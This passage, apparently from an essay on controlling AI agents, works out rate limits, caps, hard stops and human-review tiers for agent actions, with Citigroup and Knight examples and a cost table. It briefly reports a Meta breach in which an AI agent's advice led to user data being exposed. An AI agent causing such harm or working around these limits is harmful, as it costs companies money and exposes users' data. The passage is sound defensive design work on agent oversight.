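The loss from a repeating fault is roughly the loss per action times the number of actions per hour times the hours until someone stops it. If a company decides how much it can afford to lose to one fault, R, it can set a rate limit of

R/(loss per action × hours to notice).

Suppose a mistaken refund costs at most $100, staff take two hours to notice a fault, and the company can accept a loss of $50,000. The agent may then issue up to 250 refunds an hour. If it normally issues 100, the limit will rarely interfere except on unusually busy days.

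A slow fault could stay under that limit indefinitely. At 249 refunds an hour, it would cost almost $18 million in 30 days. The company therefore also needs daily and monthly limits, which can be tighter relative to normal volume because random fluctuations average out over longer periods.

These limits can be approximate, because a runaway fault is usually far larger than normal activity. Citigroup's $4 billion limit was about 69 times the trade its trader intended and less than a hundredth of the one the trader entered. Loose limits also produce few false alarms. If legitimate activity trips them ten times a month, the reviews cost $40, plus whatever the interruptions cost the business.

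The count should cover the things affected, such as rows, accounts, machines or dollars, because one command can change a million rows. It should also cover every agent that uses the same resource. Ten agents that are each limited to 250 refunds an hour can together issue 2,500 an hour, and the same faulty instruction may reach all of them.

A limit should stop the agent instead of sending a message, since Knight and Citigroup both had plenty of messages that didn't prevent their losses. If the system can't calculate a total because data are missing, it should treat the limit as exceeded. That rule would have stopped Citigroup's basket at the first check. Any temporary increase in a limit should expire automatically, so that a setting made for one crisis doesn't last for years.

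Stopping can also be dangerous. An agent halted halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and Knight's attempt to reverse its change made things worse. The company should decide in advance what state the system stops in and who may restart it. It should also test the stopping procedure on the full chain of systems, which the PRA found Citigroup had not done.

### Harms that no cap or undo period reaches

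An undo period cannot reverse a disclosure once someone has read the confidential record. ITPro reported a breach at Meta in March 2026 in which an engineer followed an AI agent's advice and exposed user data to employees who had no right to see it. Meta could withdraw their access afterwards, but it could not undo what they had already seen. A review threshold for the agent's own actions might not have prevented the breach, because the engineer acted on the advice.

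Other harms have the same property. A company can't recall an e-mail to a journalist, and it may not be able to recover a payment that has reached a fraudster. Capping the number of records an agent can read limits how many people a leak affects, but one leaked password or trade secret can do more damage than a million ordinary records.

Caps still help with these harms indirectly by freeing reviewers to concentrate on them. Suppose that 5,000 of the low tier's 100,000 actions could send data outside the company, that a $1 million cap covers all the others, and that α is 1.1. The capped actions don't justify a review. Each uncapped action has an expected loss of $11, and a $4 review prevents $8.80 of that.

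| Policy for the low tier at α = 1.1 | Cost of reviews | Remaining loss | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no review | $0 | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 |
| No cap, review everything | $400,000 | $220,000 | $620,000 |
| Cap 95,000 actions, review the other 5,000 | $20,000 | $301,000 | $321,000 |

The third policy is the cheapest as long as the cap costs less than about $299,000 a month. The policy depends on sorting actions by whether their harm can be limited or reversed, which is often easier to judge than the probability of harm.

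Review may not be enough for the uncapped group, since reviewers miss some harmful actions and α could be 1 or lower. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend setting the level of autonomy separately for each class of action and allowing none for some classes, such as certain decisions with legal effects on a person, whatever the cost of review. A company can often remove the danger of a leak instead of checking for it, for example by giving an agent that tests software invented customer records rather than real ones.
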